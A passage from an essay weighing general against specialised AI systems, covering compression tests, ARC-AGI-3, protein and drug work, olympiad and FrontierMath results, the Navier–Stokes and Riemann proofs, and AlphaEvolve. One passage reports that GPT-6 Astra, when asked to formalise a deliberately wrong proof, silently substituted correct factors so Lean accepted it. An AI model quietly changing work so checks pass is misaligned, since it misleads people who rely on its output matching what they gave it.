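If the objection is right, a network trained on several kinds of data should do worse on each kind than a network of the same size trained on that kind alone. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*. They trained small transformers on the raw bytes of text, images and audio, separately and in every combination, and then used the networks' predictions to compress new files, since better predictions produce smaller files.

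The 2024 version of *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* reports that training on several kinds of data made the networks measurably but only slightly worse on each kind. This negative transfer was small even though small networks have the least capacity to share. On files of mixed types, the broadly trained networks did much better than the narrow ones, as long as they had trained on every type in the mix. An audio specialist is still the better choice for a user who compresses only audio, but the slight loss is worth accepting when the user doesn't know what the next file will contain.

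Most of the gain on mixed files probably comes from coverage, meaning that a network with some audio training beats one with none. This gain does not require learning about images to help with sound, and such transfer was weak in these experiments. The networks failed to beat standard compression programs on types of data they had not trained on, even when they had trained on two others.

On the type of data they were trained on, however, the pretrained networks outperformed expert design. They reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 51% for a general-purpose program by Fabrice Bellard and 54% for FLAC, a format engineers designed specifically for audio. The networks needed more computation than FLAC, which requires no training and runs on any phone.

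Scale may change the result for unfamiliar data. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues note that large language models, unlike their own small networks, do transfer to types of data outside their training. In a smaller example, Bloem found that training on Wikipedia or on Linux code also improved predictions on other datasets, perhaps because both contain a wide variety of structures. Comparisons of small networks may therefore make learners seem narrower than they have to be. However, large language models are harder to test fairly, since few people know everything in their training data.

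### ARC-AGI-3

Predicting files requires no exploration. ARC-AGI-3, a test that follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning, puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it has to act to find out how they work.

A score on such a test depends partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The harness passes observations to the model, returns its actions and affects how much of the history it can still consult. If one network scored 60% with a basic harness and nearly 100% with another that managed its memory better, the difference would come from the harness. Legg and Hutter's definition treats a network and its harness together as one agent, so the two scores would belong to different agents. Giving every model the same basic harness would make comparisons between companies fairer, but the higher score would be better evidence of what the network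 can do with suitable memory.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model was a universal agent, because people designed the environments for other people to solve, and such environments are a tiny and unusual part of the computable ones. It would be much stronger evidence of general intelligence, because the model would have had to learn rules that nobody had explained to it. We still would not know how much of that ability came from the text, code and other material in the model's training, so we could not work out how many failed trials a learner without that background would have needed.

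## The record of general and specialised systems on scientific problems

AI systems have recently contributed to several open scientific problems, so the argument about generality no longer has to rely on theorems and small games. This new evidence concerns breadth across human tasks, because today's general models learned from text, code and data that people produced, and nobody has tested them on a fair sample of computable environments. A proof or drug candidate from such a model is therefore evidence about general agents but has little bearing on AIXI.

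Published successes also give too favourable a picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems solved two in a run with a fixed budget and five across all attempts, leaving 63 unsolved. Announcements of successes usually come from the company that built the model, and most omit the failures. OpenAI faced criticism for overstating GPT-5's part in solving some Erdős problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

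General models that made discoveries have also usually had help, such as a specialised program to check their answers, unpublished laboratory data, or an expert who picked a promising question.

### Proteins, enzymes and drugs

AlphaFold is the best case for specialised systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, whereas AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Its designers used a good deal of biology. For example, AlphaFold compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions on the chain that tend to change together are probably close together once it folds. It learned from shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades and put in a public database.

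In a 2020 contest, entrants predicted protein shapes that laboratories had determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's error was 2.8 ångströms. This is unusually good evidence because the organisers chose the problems and nobody could have looked up the answers.

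Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold an archetypal example of the advantage of concentrating on one field. AlphaFold does show how much a specialised system can achieve, but its main rivals were also specialised protein programs, so the contest between them did not test whether breadth makes a system worse at protein problems.

AlphaFold also does only one kind of task, predicting the shapes of proteins. It can't identify which protein is worth studying or what to do with the shape. A general model can attempt both, and it can run AlphaFold when it needs a shape, so it doesn't have to be good at predicting shapes itself.

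In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited its general model, Claude, with a part in a biological discovery. The New York Times then asked in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* how much of the work was Claude's. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

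If the group is right, people chose the problem and collected much of the evidence. Claude's contribution could still have been valuable, because four years of results may contain a pattern that nobody has noticed, and finding it in a few hours would save a lot of work. But to measure that value, we would need to know what the group would have concluded without Claude, and how much longer that would have taken. The case is therefore weak evidence that a general model can make discoveries in biology on its own, and somewhat better evidence that it can help people who already have good data.

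Drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs, suits a general model better. There are only a few thousand approved drugs to consider, and doctors already know a lot about their safety. The relevant clues are scattered through a literature too large for one person to read. Genewein and colleagues list a system by Gottweis and colleagues (2026) among the achievements of current AI. Its agents propose hypotheses, compare them in a tournament and keep working on the winners. A 2025 account describes a version built on Google's general model Gemini. Researchers set the goal and chose which suggestions to test, and some of the suggested drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

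Many compounds that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, so these results are a long way from a treatment. The tournament is useful mainly for deciding which experiments to run first. It does not test whether a drug works, because the agents that judge the hypotheses have the same kind of knowledge as the agents that propose them, and both may accept a popular mistake in the literature. Nobody has published a direct comparison with a specialised drug-repurposing program that had the same budget for laboratory tests.

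### From olympiad specialists to general models

Mathematics offers a more direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind's best mathematical systems were specialists. AlphaGeometry combined a language model, trained on about 100 million artificial geometry exercises, with a program that deduced everything it could from the known facts about a diagram. When the program got stuck, the model suggested an extra point or line. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted.

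At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems, for 35 points. They were given the problems in ordinary English and kept to the students' time limit. Google DeepMind had prepared its model for the contest with extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions, but it was still a version of a general model, and it did better than the purpose-built systems had. The comparison is not controlled, since the problems differed and a year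 of progress separated the two, but the result is evidence against the idea that a broad model must be mediocre at mathematics.

Contests then stopped being hard enough to test general models. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, scored 97.6%, or 42 problems out of 43. Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The two scores therefore come from slightly different tests, but this can explain only a small part of the rise.

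The gap between 42 out of 43 on FrontierMath and 2 out of 68 on Erdős's problems is large, even allowing for differences between the systems tested. The writer of a FrontierMath problem knows the answer, so it must be possible for somebody to reach it, which may not be true of an open problem. Success on FrontierMath is good evidence of skill with known methods, but the success rate is much higher than we should expect from the same skill on questions nobody has solved.

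Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made about 80 years ago on how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allowed. eWeek reports OpenAI's statement that a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof. OpenAI also said that it had neither trained this general reasoning model specifically for mathematics nor designed it to search through proof strategies.

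### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had found a proof that it can.

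*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the theorem that, for any viscosity, a smooth force acting only in a limited region can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while the energy stays finite. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and stretching as it speeds up.

Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how the proof keeps the force smooth. The shrinking vortex almost satisfies the equations, but it leaves an imbalance that grows without limit. An external force that cancelled it alone would become infinite too. So the proof adds small, rapid oscillations to the fluid. The vortex's flow amplifies each oscillation before viscosity damps it. On average, the oscillations carry just enough momentum to cancel the imbalance. They leave smaller errors, which further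 rounds of corrections reduce until a smooth force can supply the rest. The vortex keeps accelerating throughout. Each time the time left before the singularity falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the proof's lower bound on the highest speed slightly more than doubles.

A general model did the mathematics, but people directed the search. OpenAI chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and set agents to work on all those still open. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the web. Some groups of agents were asked to prove that singularities are impossible, and others to prove that they can occur.

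About 100 of the agents settled a similar question for the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched them to a newer version of the model during the search. Staff used another OpenAI tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this role to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The proof came 88 hours after the start.

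If all 10,000 agents had run for all 88 hours, they would have put in about 100 years of continuous work. They produced around 130 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model writes, or roughly the text of a million books. Estimates of the cost vary with what they measure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was near $1 million, while an OpenAI researcher put it at several million. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated $6–10 million at the prices OpenAI charged for its best public model. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate of about $22 million at retail prices. Even the highest figure is modest for a problem open for roughly 90 years, but the agents also had the work of human specialists to build on.

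The most important of those specialists were the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, they built singular flows by combining an infinite sequence of layers, none of which contains a singularity by itself. The force needed for the combined flow was too rough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used several companies' AI models to make the force smooth. By 22 August they had a proof for the Euler equations, verified in Lean.

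Quanta Magazine concludes that both AI projects relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, but Lei and Ren point out that the methods differ. The earlier constructions amplify finer and finer layers, whereas in OpenAI's construction the oscillations provide the momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. The agents therefore seem to have added a substantial idea to an approach that people had started. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

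### How far people have checked the proof

GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean. When the Lean code compiled, mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem, and two weeks later NPR found a consensus that it was correct. But they had learned very little from it, and several found the 166-page written proof almost unreadable.

The Lean code also does not verify the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with a school problem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the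 result.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written version needs control of four extra derivatives, which measure how sharply a function varies, while the closest result in the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof works without the stronger estimates, and the researchers accept that the Lean code establishes it. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but conclude that it needs the same expert scrutiny as any other proof.

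Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote the argument in two papers, the second of which appeared in November 2026. They claim no original contribution, but they simplified parts of the construction. For example, they match the oscillations to the complete imbalance at once, whereas OpenAI's version starts with only the leading part. People could therefore extract a readable proof from OpenAI's version in about two months.

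OpenAI's proof also takes advantage of the Clay Institute's official wording of the problem, which allows a proof of breakdown to depend on an external force, as this one does. Most people who discuss the Navier–Stokes problem mean a fluid with no external force acting on it. Scientific American reported that the problem as written was solved, but that some mathematicians might think the proof had used a loophole. The loophole did no harm and mathematicians learned something from it, but a drug that met the wording of a goal and missed its purpose would be more serious.

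### Hundreds of manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. People can't assess manuscripts as quickly as a model can write them. At two weeks each, one expert would need about 28 years to assess all 722. Lean can shorten the checking, but someone still has to decide which results are interesting.

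On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers thin out among larger numbers. He had worked closely with Claude, a general model. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

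The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day, and all its steps passed. The checkers don't establish whether the statement at the top of the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Someone has to read the statement to confirm that, which should be much easier than running the checkers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified the proof, while the newspaper's other article notes that nobody outside the team has yet reported confirming the statement. Both can be true, because specialists can run a checker without confirming the statement. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%.

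Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a 79-page paper that day on the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force. If it is right, it closes the loophole in OpenAI's result. So far it has much less support than the Riemann proof, because it depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had checked it.

Human specialists still compete with AI systems on these problems. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shown it months earlier to other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it holds up, he will have matched the general model on this problem, though without a computer-checked proof.

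### Engineering with an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines general language models with a narrow test. The user supplies a program and an evaluator that scores it, for example by measuring how long it takes to run. The models suggest changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the better ones as starting points for further changes. Like Levin search, AlphaEvolve depends on being able to check every candidate. But its models suggest changes that a programmer might try, so it can skip nearly all of the useless programs that Levin search would run.

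One of AlphaEvolve's results is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64. A method known since 1969 takes 49 and also works when the entries are themselves large matrices. Going from 49 to 48 saves only 2%, but multiplying larger matrices uses the method repeatedly, so the saving compounds.

Google DeepMind had already built a specialised system for this task, AlphaTensor, in 2022. It found a method that uses 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1. For ordinary numbers, it could not improve on 49. AlphaEvolve did, and it also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres and part of a chip's circuit design. Anyone can check the multiplication method by working through the algebra, but the data-centre gains are Google's own figures.

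Here a general method overtook a specialist, but people had chosen the problems and written the evaluators. An evaluator contains knowledge about what counts as a good answer, and for some problems writing one is the hard part. An evaluator for a program's speed is easy to write, but one for a drug's effect on patients would be extremely hard.

Genewein and colleagues list more recent engineering feats by general AI systems. These include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. They cite these cases without assessing them. An engineer can test both kinds of work quickly, by running the translated program or trying an attack.

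### When experts judge the result

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work without such a test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions.

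Two papers are a very small sample, and the people who judged the agents had their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harder to please. Newer models have since come out. But the pattern is still informative, because the agents could do the part of the work that a computer tests at once, such as writing a program that runs. Researchers have no such immediate test for whether an experiment answers the right question or whether its result is strong enough to support the conclusion.

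The contrast with Navier–Stokes is partly due to how the questions were posed. The Clay Institute had stated its problem precisely, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. In an open-ended project, the agent must decide these things itself and notice when it has decided badly. Understanding AI similarly suggests that the ability needed for the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve famous problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

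### What the general models needed

In every case, people chose the problem or supplied a list of problems to try.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Specialised help | How a specialist compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein shapes | Biologists | Decades of measured shapes and a design based on biology | AlphaFold is the specialist, and its contest included no comparable general system |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its own account | The group's findings | No direct comparison |
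| Drug repurposing | Researchers | Biomedical literature and laboratory tests | No direct comparison |
| Olympiad problems | The organisers | Extra mathematical training for Google DeepMind's general model | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry scored lower a year earlier |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI staff, after rumours | Published mathematics, code and Lean | Human specialists were close, with help from AI |
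| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | His choice of approach, and Lean | A proof written without AI is under review |
| Multiplying tables | Google DeepMind's researchers | An automatic evaluator | AlphaTensor did worse on ordinary numbers |
| Open-ended AI research | The authors of two unpublished papers | No automatic test of the conclusions | The original authors rejected the agents' results |

The general models did most of the intellectual work in several of these cases, but they rarely succeeded without a narrow tool such as Lean. Lean can check a proof in any field of mathematics but is useless for almost everything else. Its reliability allowed mathematicians to accept results from a model that makes mistakes. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest available specialised systems for science and medicine, and combining them where necessary. The successful systems partly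 follow this advice, but a general model usually combines the specialised systems and also produces most of the ideas.

The cost of checking also affects how much specialised knowledge is worth. In the earlier example of 1,000 compounds, each trial cost a million dollars, so a chemist who could narrow the list to ten saved nearly half a billion. If a computer could check each compound for one cent, testing all 1,000 would cost $10, and the chemist could save at most $10. A general model can therefore make up for a lack of specialised knowledge most easily where checks are cheap.

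The successes fit this pattern, but part of it may be due to timing, because results that take minutes to check appear first. If a general model proposed an excellent drug today, trials would take years to confirm it. The lack of confirmed cures from general models is therefore weak evidence that they can't find any, and the enzyme and leukaemia results weakly suggest that they can.

Specialists also keep an advantage when people need the same kind of answer repeatedly. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a typical protein in minutes on a single graphics processor, and its developers have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Using a large group of general agents to predict each one would waste an enormous amount of computation, even if the agents were just as accurate. A problem that only needs to be solved once, such as Navier–Stokes, lacks the repeated use that would justify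 the effort of building a specialist.

General systems may quickly become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a search that costs $10 million in 2026 would cost about $10,000 five years later. Cheaper computation would let general models attempt many more problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, but it would not shorten a drug trial.
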